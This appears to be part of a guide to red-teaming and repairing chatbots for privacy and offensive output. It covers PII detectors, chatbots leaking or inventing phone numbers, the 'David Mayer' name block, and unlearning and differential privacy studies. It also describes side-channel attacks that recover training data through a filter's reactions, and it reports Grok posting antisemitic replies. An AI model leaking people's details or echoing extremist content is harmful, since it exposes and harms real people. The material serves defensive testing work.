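| Pattern matching | The characters of a possible detail and a few around them | Details with a fixed format, such as email addresses | Names, usernames and unusual formats |
| Named-entity recognition | The sentence | Names of people, organisations and places | Which of several people with the same name the reply means |
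| Trained detector | The sentence or the whole reply | Details without a fixed format, such as postal addresses | Whether the sentence around the detail is true |
| List of blocked names | The exact words on the list | Those words, in any context | Everyone who isn't on the list |
| Match against training text | The reply and an index of the training data | Copied passages | Reworded copies and invented details |

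A pattern describes the shape of a detail, such as three digits, three digits and four digits. On its own, that shape also fits many part numbers and book codes, so programmers add rules. The phone detector that Subramani and colleagues wrote for numbers without a country code works in five steps:

1. Find ten digits in the right grouping, with a space before them and no further digit after them.
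2. Search the 20 characters before the match for words such as "isbn", "patent" and "ticket", and drop the match if one appears.
3. Drop the match if the text before it contains hardly any letters, as in a long dump of numbers.
4. Check the area code and the next three digits against the North American numbering plan.
5. Drop well-known placeholders such as 1234567890.

Each rule removes false alarms but can also remove real numbers. The word list in step 2 includes the # sign, so the detector as described would discard the number in "Phone #: 212-555-0147". The detector also covers only US and Canadian numbers, so it would miss Spanish mobile numbers, which have nine digits.

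Payment card numbers are easier to check than phone numbers, which have no check digit. The last digit of a card number depends on the others, so a program can reject about nine in ten random strings of the right length. If a chatbot streams its replies, a pattern filter has to hold back the text from the first digit until the number ends. Otherwise the user will have read nine digits of a ten-digit phone number before the pattern matches.

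A named-entity recogniser is a model that labels stretches of text as people, organisations, places and so on. It can find names even though they have no fixed format. But most names in a chatbot's replies are harmless, since they belong to authors, politicians or characters in novels. Redacting all of them would make the chatbot useless for many tasks, so a developer would normally act on a name only when it appears with something more sensitive, such as a home address or a diagnosis.

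Trained detectors learn from examples in which people or programs have marked the personal details. They can use context to recognise that "the blue house opposite the school on Mill Lane" describes where somebody lives. Several are open models that developers can run on their own computers, without sending customers' conversations to another company. Nvidia's GLiNER-PII, released in 2025, belongs to a family of models that take a list of labels in ordinary words, such as "phone number", and find the text that fits them. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, released in 2026, uses a fixed set of labels and aims to mark private people's details while leaving public information alone.

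Microsoft's Presidio combines patterns with named-entity recognition to detect personal data. Subramani and colleagues write that model-based tools like it slightly outperform patterns alone but are too slow for training sets with hundreds of billions of tokens. Speed matters less for an output filter, which reads only a few hundred tokens per reply.

### How often a pattern is right

Subramani and colleagues based their estimates for the Pile on a hand check of 250 matches for each kind of personal detail. The sample covered five kinds of source, including academic papers, web pages and dialogue.

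| Detail | Matches in the Pile | Estimated real details | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 16,389,977 | 12,623,478 | 77% |
| IP address | 7,801,628 | 4,411,309 | 57% |
| Phone number | 1,275,862 | 278,332 | 22% |
| Phone number with +1 | 172,326 | 28,987 | 17% |

The detector's precision for phone numbers is 22% (278,332 ÷ 1,275,862), meaning that most of the strings it flagged were something else. Precision is much higher for email addresses because few other strings have an @ sign followed by a domain. For phone numbers, the rules were still a large improvement on the older patterns that Elazar and colleagues had used, which were almost never right in the same check.

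The 22% is a rough estimate. The paper's other results imply that 61 of the 250 phone matches in the sample were real, and a sample of that size has a margin of error of about five percentage points. The true margin is probably wider, because the researchers weighted the five kinds of source by the number of matches in each.

Subramani and colleagues also measured only the detectors' precision. To measure recall, people would have to read whole documents and look for details that the detectors had missed. The researchers considered this infeasible without a large pool of annotators, who would then see the personal data themselves. A developer who uses these detectors therefore doesn't know how many details they miss.

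All these figures come from training text, and a filter on a chatbot's replies would perform differently. The Pile is full of patents, code and research papers, where long numbers are common. When a user asks for a pharmacy's number and the reply contains ten digits, they are very probably a phone number. But the filter is meant to catch *private* numbers, and by that standard its precision could be far below 22%. If a chatbot gives out 1,000 phone numbers, of which 990 belong to businesses and 10 to private people, a pattern that matches all 1,000 has 100% recall but only 1% precision.

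### The phone numbers that chatbots gave out in 2026

On May 13, 2026, MIT Technology Review published a report by Eileen Guo about people whose phone numbers chatbots had given out. One was a software developer in Israel who, according to Gizmodo, started getting customer service calls after Gemini gave out his number. The evidence is weaker for the Reddit user whose callers wanted a lawyer or a locksmith, because it comes from the user's own post. Guo also covered research by Yael Eiger, Meira Gilbert and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva on how chatbots can be used to find information about individuals. *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (2026), a notice from Eiger's lab, the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab, describes the work as ongoing and gives no results.

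Matt Novak, who wrote Gizmodo's article, asked five chatbots for his own phone number. ChatGPT gave one that he had used for many years before moving to Australia, along with an old address. Novak recognised both as his own. They seem to have come from a PDF of a public-records request he sent to a US government agency in 2016. When he asked for another number in California, ChatGPT gave him one for a different Matt Novak.

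Grok, Claude, Perplexity and Gemini refused to give Novak's phone number, but Perplexity gave his username on Signal, a messaging app. When Novak entered a number that he gives out freely, Gemini correctly named him as its owner. Pattern matching would probably have missed both replies. A username has no fixed format. Gemini's answer contained a name but no digits, so a filter would have needed the user's message to recognise what the answer disclosed. Novak's test involved only one person, so it can't rank the products. It also can't show whether the refusals came from filters or from the models' training.

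The Spanish engineer's case is the best documented. Pérez Colomé (2026), in *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono la IA*, gives only his first name because Fernando didn't want the problem to affect his work. In August, a woman messaged him on WhatsApp demanding a refund for an online pharmacy order. When he explained that he was a private individual, she apologised and sent a screenshot in which Google's Gemini Flash gave his number as the pharmacy's. By the end of October, he had received at least eight calls or messages, including enquiries about a mango delivery in Toledo, a used mountain bike and where to take a car for cleaning.

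When Fernando could trace the error, the source was nearly always Gemini Flash. The exception was ChatGPT, which gave his number to a Russian man looking for work as a restaurant cook. The screenshot is good evidence for the pharmacy case, but the other cases depend more on what Fernando could learn from the people who contacted him. Later articles retell El País's November 20 report, so they don't independently confirm the story.

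The mistake also exposed other people. One woman, who thought she was messaging a clinic, asked Fernando about a gynaecological treatment, and WhatsApp showed him her name and photo. A count of personal details in chatbots' replies would not include hers.

### Where Fernando's number came from

According to Radar Digital, Google told El País that the cause might be a hallucination, an answer the model had made up. The articles on the case give no explanation from OpenAI. An ordinary web search for the number returned nothing.

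Fernando has had the number since 2021 and suspects it once belonged to a company. Linda Petrini, an AI safety researcher, thinks it may have appeared on commercial pages and reached the chatbots from there. *Cuando la IA da tu número de teléfono a desconocidos* (Rueda, 2026) presents a version of this theory as the explanation, saying that a model learned to associate the number with a word such as "pharmacy". Nobody has found a page that would confirm this theory.

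The variety of the calls counts somewhat against the theory. Elia (2026) points out in *ChatGPT y Gemini dan por error el móvil de un particular* that the businesses had no apparent connection with one another. If the number had once belonged to a single company, most of the errors should have involved that company or its trade. A directory page listing many businesses could have led to more varied errors.

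José Hernández-Orallo, a professor at the Polytechnic University of Valencia, suggests that the models may have generated the number without drawing on any business record. Language models don't choose digits evenly, so some combinations come up more often than others. There is also a selection effect, because if chatbots invent many Spanish mobile numbers, the person whose number comes up most often is the one likely to notice and talk to a newspaper. Still, it is unclear why products from two companies would generate the same nine digits, and neither company has published the logs that could settle the question.

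### Checking a number against a source

None of the detectors described so far would have reliably stopped Fernando's number. A pattern would match his number and the pharmacy's real one equally well. Spanish mobile numbers start with 6 or 7, so a filter could flag those and pass landlines, but it would also flag the many small businesses that take WhatsApp messages on a mobile. A trained detector might do worse than a pattern, because it relies on the surrounding sentence, which presented the number as a pharmacy's. A detector designed to leave business numbers alone would probably let it through.

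What was wrong with the reply was the link between the number and the business, so a filter has to check that link. In a chatbot that can search the web, the check could run as follows:

1. A detector finds the phone number in the draft and the business that the draft connects it with.
2. A program looks up the business in a trusted record, such as its own website or a verified directory entry.
3. The program removes spaces, punctuation and country codes from both numbers and compares them.
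4. If they match, the system releases the reply. If they don't, or if no record exists, it removes the number and offers a link to the business's website.

This check would stop both invented and memorised numbers, provided they did not appear in the trusted record. A search for Fernando's number found nothing, so a rule requiring at least one page that linked the number to the pharmacy would probably have stopped it.

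Suppose that a chatbot drafts 10,000 replies with business numbers, of which 100 are wrong. Suppose also that the check finds a matching record for 90% of the correct numbers and 5% of the wrong ones. (These rates are assumptions.) The results would be:

| | Released | Withheld | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct number | 8,910 | 990 | 9,900 |
| Wrong number | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Total | 8,915 | 1,085 | 10,000 |

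The share of released numbers that are wrong falls from 1% to less than 0.06%. However, the filter also withholds 990 correct numbers, probably most often those of small businesses without a website, and each lookup delays replies that contain a number. A simpler version skips the lookup and releases a number only if it appears in search results the chatbot has already retrieved.

Either version depends on the quality of the source. Petrini, quoted by Rueda, says Google's AI summaries have shown fake customer service numbers that scammers had placed online. A check that accepted any page containing the number would have approved those. Google says it prioritises official numbers where possible and is strengthening its protections against spam. Even a business's own page can be out of date, and phone companies reassign old numbers to new customers. If Fernando's number once belonged to a company,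 that company's outdated website could still cause the check to approve it.

The check also can't determine whether the system should disclose a private person's correct number. ChatGPT's answer to Novak would have matched the 2016 PDF. For requests like his, the system needs a rule about whose details it may give out, and finding a detail on a public page may not be a good enough reason to repeat it. A developer could, for example, allow contact details that people publish on their own professional pages and withhold those that appear only in scanned documents or old directories. Gemini did something similar in Novak's test, whether by design or not, when it refused to give a phone number and offered two email addresses he had chosen to make public.

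People whose details a chatbot keeps giving out can ask the company to stop. Petrini says that Fernando could ask Google and OpenAI to remove his number under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). An output filter could then block that exact number. This would be fairly precise, because a phone number normally has only one subscriber at a time. But the company would have to store the number to block it, and unblock it if it passed to somebody else. The filter would also help only people who had found out about the problem, as Fernando did when a stranger sent him a screenshot.

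### Blocking a name: "David Mayer"

Blocking names is much less precise than blocking numbers. In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT would not write the name "David Mayer". It showed an error message and ended the chat. Other users soon found that the names Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza had the same effect.

Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributes the problem to a hard-coded filter outside the language model, which stopped the output before it reached the user. The names worked normally in OpenAI's API and its test site for developers, which suggests that the filter was part of the ChatGPT product. 404 Media reported that the chat also ended when users asked about the name indirectly, as expected if the filter checks the model's output.

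OpenAI lifted the block on "David Mayer" by December 3, and a spokesperson told the Guardian that "one of our tools mistakenly flagged this name". In a statement quoted by Mind Matters, the company attributed the flag to internal privacy tools and said that ChatGPT may sometimes withhold information about people to protect their privacy. It declined to say whether the error was related to an erasure request. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that the other five names remained blocked after the fix.

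The Independent also asked ChatGPT, whose answer mentioned privacy concerns, biased data and filtering. That answer isn't evidence of the cause, because the model generates plausible explanations and nothing suggests that it had access to the filter's settings or history.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows which David Mayer the tool had flagged, or whether it had flagged a particular person at all. Many users suspected David Mayer de Rothschild, a member of the banking family. According to ZME Science, he told the Guardian that he had never asked for his name to be removed, and ChatGPT would discuss "David de Rothschild". A historian was also called David Mayer. Ars Technica guessed that hundreds or thousands of people share the name, and gave the example of a teacher who asks for help sorting a class list, which ChatGPT would have refused to do if one pupil was called David Mayer.

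OpenAI didn't explain why it blocked the other names, but their history is clearer. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had exposed corporate misconduct, threatened to sue after ChatGPT falsely claimed that he had gone to prison for bribery. According to Ars Technica, OpenAI settled in April 2023 by agreeing to filter out the false statements. A few months later, the website noticed that ChatGPT stopped at his name. Jonathan Turley, a law professor, had written that ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment scandal about him and cited a newspaper article that didn't exist. He told 404 Media that he had not sued and that OpenAI had never contacted him.

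ChatGPT still wrote the name of Mark Walters, who had sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023, so a lawsuit alone wasn't enough to get a name onto the list. Names may also have been added because people asked OpenAI to erase their data. Scorza sat on the board of Italy's data protection authority, and Zittrain, a law professor, had often spoken about the "right to be forgotten", which lets people ask for the removal of information about them. These facts fit that explanation, but neither OpenAI nor the public record confirms it.

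Hood's case shows why a developer might choose such a crude filter. To block only the false story he complained about, a filter would have to distinguish "Hood went to prison for bribery" from "Hood exposed bribery" in any wording and any language. A guard model might manage this most of the time, but a company facing a defamation claim may want a filter that never fails. Blocking the name comes close to that, though it also suppresses every true statement about Hood and about everyone else called Brian Hood.

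A developer could narrow the rule by requiring a second identifying detail, such as the person's town or profession. This would spare most people who share the name, but it would miss replies that leave the detail out. The system could also withhold one sentence and continue the conversation, which would have spared the teacher most of the inconvenience.

If a filter ends the chat whenever a certain word appears, anyone who knows the word can use it to interfere. Ars Technica pointed out that a website owner could add a blocked name to a page to keep ChatGPT from processing it. Within days, users had found six blocked names by trial and error, which brought more attention to people who may have wanted less.

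### Matching replies against the training text

A developer who has the training data can check each reply against it and block copied passages. Perez and colleagues used this kind of search to find 13-word overlaps after the replies had been generated. To block copied text as the model writes it, a developer would need a very fast search.

Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues built a filter to stop a language model from repeating its training data verbatim (*Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, 2022). Before the model adds a token, a program checks whether that token and the ones just before it form a sequence of a set length that occurs in the training data. If they do, the model has to choose a different token, so the reply can never contain a copied sequence of that length.

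To make the check fast, the team used a Bloom filter, a compact way to store a very large set. It consists of a long row of bits that all start at 0. For each training sequence, several fixed formulas called hash functions each pick out one position in the row, and the program sets those bits to 1. To look up a new sequence, it computes the positions in the same way and reports a match if all the bits there are 1. The program never misses a stored sequence. It sometimes reports a match for a sequence that isn't stored, because other entries have happened to set the same bits. With *N* stored sequences, *m* bits and *h* hash functions, the chance of this is about

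false positive rate ≈ (1 − e^(−hN/m))ʰ

A Bloom filter with ten bits per sequence and seven hash functions has a false-positive rate of 0.8%. Such a filter for all the overlapping sequences in the Pile's 383 billion tokens would take up at most about 480 gigabytes, and less if many of them repeat.

The filter blocked exact copies as designed but didn't stop the leakage. The model often wrote near copies instead, with small differences that left the content intact. Slight changes to the style of the request could also produce near copies, and sometimes the original request was enough. Ippolito and colleagues concluded that exact copying is too narrow a definition of memorisation.

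This kind of filter works particularly badly for contact details. A phone number or email address may be shorter than the sequences the filter checks, so a memorised one can pass when the sentence around it is new. Checking shorter sequences would catch more details, but it would also block ordinary phrases such as "please do not hesitate to contact us". The filter could also cause a new harm, because a model that is blocked from writing the last digit of a memorised phone number may write a different digit and give out somebody else's number.

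A filter that blocks exact matches with the training data doesn't distinguish private text from public text, so it would also block details that users need to be exactly right, such as a crisis line's number or a pharmacy's address. It would miss an invented phone number that happens to belong to a real person if that number wasn't in the training data.

### What the filter's reactions reveal

*Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) describes a different problem. A filter that blocks training text can reveal whether a particular passage was in the training data. Someone who can get the model to write that passage can see whether the filter blocks it. This gives a nearly certain answer, whereas ordinary membership inference was barely better than chance in Luo and colleagues' tests.

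A Bloom filter's false positives do little to hide whether a sentence was in the training data. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that a certain sentence was included. If the false positive rate is 0.8%, one match raises that chance to about 55%. A second match, on another part of the same sentence, raises it to about 99%, if false positives on the two parts are independent.

The leak can go beyond confirming a guess. Debenedetti and colleagues showed that an attacker could use such a filter to recover private cryptographic keys from the training data, even when the model had not memorised them, because the filter had stored them. Adding the filter therefore created a risk for people whose data the model alone would never have revealed.

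Later work has mostly changed what happens after a match. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, originally offered an option to block suggestions that matched public code, and GitHub later added a way to show users the matching code with its source and licence. This suits open-source code, whose authors usually want credit, but showing the source of a private phone number would make the disclosure worse. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement*, use a Bloom filter to find long copied passages and have a model rewrite them until the match disappears. The system can decline to answer if the rewriting fails. Rewording may solve a copyright problem, but a reworded passage can still disclose someone's home address.

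Rewriting also makes the filter's reaction less obvious than a sudden stop, but an attacker who asks for an exact passage and receives an altered one still gets some evidence that the filter acted. A developer could weaken this signal by limiting repeated attempts and by giving the same refusal for every kind of block, so that users can't tell which filter responded. The developer could also skip the check for text that the user has already typed into the conversation, since repeating it discloses nothing new to that user. This would remove the simplest way to test a guess, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who got the model to write the passage without first typing it themselves.

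## Repairing, retesting and reporting

### Where to make the repair

When testers find a failure, the developer first has to work out which part of the system caused it. A simple method is to rerun the failing test case with one part changed at a time. For example, a tester can switch off web search to see whether a phone number in the output came from there. If a shop's chatbot stops insulting customers once the developer removes the shop's instructions, the instructions need rewriting. If the bare model still fails, the cause is in its weights, the parameters set during training.

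The developer can then act at four points. The times below are rough and depend on the size of the model.

| Repair | How soon it works | Main cost | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the training data | Months, when the next model is ready | Retraining | Anything the cleaning missed, and every older model |
| Train the model further | Days to weeks | New examples, computation, possible damage to other abilities | Much of what the model has memorised |
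| Rewrite the system instructions | Minutes to hours | Very little, apart from testing | The weights, and the chance that the model ignores the instructions |
| Change the output filter | Minutes for one blocked number, weeks for a new classifier | A check on every reply, and over-blocking | The weights |

Deleting individual documents usually does little to stop offensive replies, because a model can compose insults it has never read. There are exceptions, such as a joke about dyslexia that occurred 546 times in the training data of Perez and colleagues' chatbot. The same chatbot gave bad answers about being invisible, and a weakness like that is better addressed by further training on similar questions with acceptable answers. A phone number is a specific string, so the developer can block it immediately and delete it from the data before training the next model.

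Retraining immediately is rarely an option. *LACUNA* (2026), which describes test models for studying how to remove personal data, calls filtering the data and retraining the most straightforward solution but considers it infeasible because current models cost too much to retrain. But companies regularly train new models, and cleaning the data for the next one costs much less than an extra training run.

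A filter protects only people who use the filtered service. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filter or the system instructions, and the developer can't recall copies people already have. For a model with public weights, repairs made before release therefore matter most.

### Cleaning the training data

Deduplication, which removes repeated text from the training data, is an obvious repair for memorised personal data because models leak repeated details far more often than rare ones. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* compares models of 1.5 billion parameters trained with and without deduplication. Among sequences that occurred fewer than 35 times in the original data, the model trained on deduplicated data memorised 1.2%, compared with 3.6% for the other model. Deduplication made no difference for sequences repeated more than about 100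 times, probably because the software missed some near copies.

Near copies matter because a model can learn a passage from several slightly different versions. For one experiment in *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024), researchers planted ten copies of a passage in the training data, then tested whether the finished model showed signs of having seen it. Changing four tokens in the copies lowered the test's AUROC only from 0.90 to 0.87. Deduplication software that looks for long identical runs could miss such copies. It could also miss a phone number that appears on fifty different pages, because the number is much shorter than those runs.

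Scrubbing finds personal details in the data and replaces them with placeholders. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) tested it on medical and legal conversations containing invented personal details. The conversations were scrubbed with Microsoft's Presidio before a model was fine-tuned on them. Presidio handled email addresses fairly well but missed nearly half the mentions of locations. It also mistook some medication quantities for dates of birth.

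Scrubbing also caused the model to sometimes write a placeholder such as "PERSON" instead of the real name when a user supplied a document or asked about a hospital. Its replies contained no placeholders in 64.3% of the medical turns that needed personal details and 84.8% of the legal ones, compared with 100% for a model trained on the original text. General measures of quality barely changed, so a developer who looked only at those would have missed the problem.

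A scrubber also removes only the kinds of detail it was designed to find. Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, trained two models on 5,000 computer-generated medical records plus 100 planted ones, each containing an invented drug name and repeated up to 64 times. OpenAI's Privacy Filter removed names and addresses but left the drug names, and models trained on the scrubbed records generally memorised the drug names about as well as models trained on the originals. A rare drug or diagnosis can identify a patient too, though this result doesn't show that scrubbing fails to protect phone numbers.

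Zhao and colleagues got better results by having a language model rewrite each record, instructed to replace anything rare enough to identify the patient. With GPT-5.5 as the rewriter, the drug names remained hard to extract even after 64 repetitions, and models trained on the rewritten records predicted new medical records almost as well as those trained on the originals. The method has no mathematical guarantee, and each result comes from a single training run. Rewriting can also introduce errors. In the paper's example, the rewritten record gives imatinib, a cancer drug, to a patient whose listed problems are high blood pressure and tooth decay.

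*Hubble* (2025) reports that if a sensitive detail has to stay in the data, models can also be made to memorise it less by diluting it in a larger training set or placing it early in training. But later training can bring early details back, as happened in an experiment on email addresses described below.

### Differential privacy

To train a model with differential privacy, a program usually computes how each example would adjust the model's parameters, cuts any adjustment that exceeds a fixed size, and adds random noise to the total, which limits each example's influence. If *D* and *D′* are training sets that differ in one example, then for any set of outcomes *S*

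Pr(outcome in S | D) ≤ e^ε × Pr(outcome in S | D′) + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a very small allowance for exceptions.

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a billion-parameter Google model that received all its main training in this way, with ε at most 2 and δ about one in ten billion. Since e² is about 7.4, one example can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most about 7.4, plus the small addition δ allows. Suppose a model trained without a certain page would produce the phone number on it once in a billion tries. Training on the page could raise that to at most about 7.5 in a billion, averaged over the randomness in training.

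Google then ran a prefix probe on roughly a million samples of the training data, giving the model 50 tokens from each and checking whether its next 50 matched the source. Google detected no memorisation, even counting near copies, whereas every earlier Gemma model had memorised some of its data. By the rule of three, no hits in a million independent tests would put the memorisation rate for this kind of prompt below about three in a million.

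The guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, not one person. A number that appears in several sequences is less protected, and Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times. The general bound for seven copies is e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, which guarantees very little. The probe's results suggest actual leakage is much lower than this worst case.

The loss of ability is large. VaultGemma answered 11% of the questions in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, compared with 40% for Gemma 3, an ordinary model of the same size. Sinha and colleagues judged it as useful overall as ordinary models from about five years earlier.

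A developer can instead apply differential privacy only while training an existing model further, but this does not protect details the model has already memorised. It may also increase factual errors. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-J on new Wikipedia articles and had it write articles on the same topics. For topics in AI, an automatic checker found that 37.7% of the model's claims were correct after ordinary training, 33.8% with ε at 16 and 31.6% with ε at 8. The drop at 16 could be due to chance, but human reviewers of a smaller sample also found more unsupported claims in the private model's articles.

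Ramesh and colleagues found that a fact had to appear several times before a privately trained model learned it, and that the model often wrote something false instead of leaving the fact out. With phone numbers, this could replace one harm with another, because a model that hasn't learned a pharmacy's number may invent one that belongs to somebody else.

### Unlearning

Unlearning aims to make a finished model behave as if it had never seen certain data, without retraining it from scratch. *PrivUn* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 methods on a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 that the researchers had trained on personal details from the Enron emails and on news articles. They asked each model for the details directly, then with a few examples in the prompt, and then after brief further training on 50 examples. The table shows the share of details recovered when a fifth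 of them were to be forgotten. The last column scores the model's answers about the news, and higher is better.

| Model | Direct question | Examples in prompt | After further training | News score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 14.5% | 29.9% | 60.6% | 27.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.5% | 0.5% | 54.3% | 26.7 |
| DPO | 0.0% | 30.6% | 66.0% | 10.0 |
| RMU | 0.0% | 0.0% | 18.3% | 8.4 |
| Never trained on the details | 0.02% | 5.0% | 13.1% | 26.7 |

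Gradient ascent trains the model to make the details less probable, DPO trains it to prefer a different answer, and RMU changes its internal activity. All three passed the direct test, but after gradient ascent or DPO, a little more training brought most of the details back. RMU came closest to the model that had never received the details in this training, but it ruined the answers about the news. Some methods backfired, including one meant to overwrite the details with other answers, which raised direct leakage to 40.7%.

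The bottom row is the right baseline, because even that model produced 13.1% of the details after further training. It may have guessed them from Enron's address format, or Llama's original training data may have included some of the emails. The comparison is rough, since some models were trained on the 50 examples three times and others ten times.

In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) examined five unlearning methods with full access to the models' token probabilities. One method seemed to have erased a set of postcodes completely, but the researchers recovered nearly 97% of that information from a recognisable trace the unlearning had left in the probabilities. The same technique recovered nothing from a model that had never seen the postcodes. The test covered only five invented people's postcodes, each requested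 in four ways, so the exact percentage means little.

These attacks need the weights, the token probabilities or a service for training the model further. A chatbot customer usually has none of these, so unlearning can reduce what ordinary users see, much as a filter does. If the developer plans to publish the weights, the evidence so far gives little reason to rely on unlearning.

### When removing one person's data exposes another's

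Even full retraining can have side effects. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) inserted Enron email addresses into Wikipedia text, each address only once, and trained GPT-2 XL further on that text. They checked beforehand that the model didn't already produce the addresses. They then gave the trained model 25,000 short openings from web pages and searched its output for addresses from the training text.

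To simulate people asking a company to delete their data, the researchers removed every address they had extracted, trained the original model again on the remaining data, and repeated the same 25,000 prompts. The removed addresses no longer appeared, but the new model produced others that the first had not. The prompts stopped producing addresses after four rounds of removal and retraining. Removing a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones.

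Training the same model twice can give slightly different results, so the team also trained five models without removing anything. In every trial, the models trained after removals revealed more new addresses than the models trained without removals did. The newly exposed addresses had already been fairly probable under the first model, which suggests that they were close to being extractable. Different prompts might have revealed some of them from the start.

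Adding data had a larger effect. The researchers trained ten models, the first on 10% of the addresses, the second on those plus another 10%, and so on. With random sampling, they extracted 57 addresses from the model trained on half of them and 283 from the model trained on all of them. Some of the increase is because there were more addresses to find. But they also extracted about 7.5 times as many of the addresses in the first 10% from the last model as from the first.

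Names seem to explain part of this, since training on one person's address can apparently help the model reproduce the address of someone who shares a name. In a separate experiment, the researchers found 177 addresses that the model had trained on earlier but produced only after further training on other text. When they removed text containing the names in those addresses and repeated the further training, the model produced only 10 of them.

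These results come from a fairly small model and one kind of personal data. Deletion did protect the people whose data was removed, so the results aren't a reason to refuse deletion requests. But a developer who retrains after a request should repeat the extraction tests for everyone in the data, including people whose data was used in earlier stages of training.

### When the filter is also the judge

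Developers often have one good classifier for offensive text and may want to use it both to filter replies and to judge whether the filter works. Suppose 10,000 test cases draw 100 offensive replies, of which the classifier recognises 80 and misses 20. For simplicity, assume it raises no false alarms. The developer installs it as a filter, repeats the test and uses the same classifier to judge the replies that get through.

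| | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive replies that reach the user | 100 | 20 |
| Offensive replies the classifier reports | 80 | 0 |

The filter cuts the actual failure rate from 1% to 0.2%, but the retest measures a rate of zero because the same classifier both filters and scores the replies. The measured rate would be zero however many offensive replies the classifier missed. The retest can't detect over-blocking either, because the classifier would label a wrongly blocked reply as offensive again.

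A second classifier helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If each catches 80% of offensive replies and their errors are unrelated, the second will catch 16 of the 20 that the first misses in every 100. Two classifiers trained on similar examples will probably miss some of the same offensive replies, so the second will catch fewer than 16.

People should therefore read some of the released replies as well. With 20 failures among 9,920 replies, a random sample of 500 has about a 36% chance of containing none of them. The developer would have to check about 1,400 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Adding replies that scored just below the filter's threshold and replies on subjects the classifier handles badly is a more efficient way to find failures, but the developer has to count these separately from the random sample because they don't represent ordinary output.

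The retest also needs new test cases. If the developer adds the 20 missed replies to the classifier's training data, the classifier will probably catch them next time, but that is little evidence that it can catch similar ones. A red model rewarded by the same classifier can't supply good new cases, because its search finds only replies that the classifier detects.

### Testing after every change

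A change that looks minor can undo earlier safety work. On July 8, 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In a public apology on July 12, xAI blamed an update to code that fed into the bot, not the underlying language model. The company said the update, which was live for 16 hours, contained old instructions that told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to match the tone of the post it was answering. This led Grok to echo extremist posts, according to xAI. The company said it found the responsible lines by experimenting with the instructions, then removed them.

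If the company's own account is right, even the most thorough tests of the language model alone would have missed the fault. A short test of the complete product, with some hateful posts for it to answer, might well have caught it before release.

Repairs can cause failures too. Attempts to protect privacy produced both the scrubbed model that wrote "PERSON" in place of a hospital's name and the unlearning method that nearly tripled direct leakage. A retest should therefore include the original failures, new attacks, harmless requests that the model might now handle badly, and tests for the kind of harm the repair did not target. After a small change to the instructions, a developer might run a few hundred automated cases within the hour and save the full campaign for a new model.

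Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, recommend "break-fix cycles", in which testers attack a system and developers repair it, repeatedly, until it withstands a wide range of attacks. Microsoft used this method on its Phi-3 models. The team doesn't expect ever to finish this work, and aims to make attacks more expensive.

### What to put in a report

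Readers of a red-teaming report need to know what the testers tested and how. Feffer and colleagues propose a list of questions that covers the version of the system, its existing safeguards, the testers and their resources, the criteria for success, and who is responsible for repairs. Adding what a reader needs to interpret the failure rate, an invented report on the shop's chatbot might include:

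| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| System version | Release 4.2, with the shop's instructions of May 3 |
| Filters | Output filter on at its normal threshold, then a second run with it off |
| Testers | Twelve paid testers working in English or Spanish, and one red model |
| Attempts | 10,000 test cases, one reply each |
| Policy | Version 7, under which mild swearing is not a failure |
| Judge | A classifier separate from the filter, with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 0.1% |
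| Result, filter on | 26 replies flagged, 16 confirmed by hand, about 20 failures estimated in all |
| Result, filter off | About 100 failures estimated |
| Unresolved | Insults in Spanish slang, with a named person responsible for the repair |

For personal data, the report also needs to give separate counts of the details that were real and the details that were probably memorised, and to identify the records the testers searched to get these counts.

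Published disclosures can be much narrower. In the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google reports finding no personal information in the outputs it classed as memorised. This evidence is useful, but it comes from the same kind of prefix probe as VaultGemma's. Such a probe doesn't cover a private number that a chatbot invents, finds on the web or produces in answer to a simple question, so it couldn't rule out a case like Fernando's.

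Feffer and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises, most of them run by AI companies, and found no common standard for disclosure. Only three published specific examples of harmful output, and only one of those, by Ganguli and colleagues, released its full set of attacks. Reports usually gave the cost of crowdworkers but not of expert testers. Some testers with limited time kept returning to subjects where the model failed easily and left harder ones unexplored. Feffer and colleagues accept that red-teaming can be useful, but argue that presenting such a loosely defined activity as the answer to every safety concern verges on "security theater".

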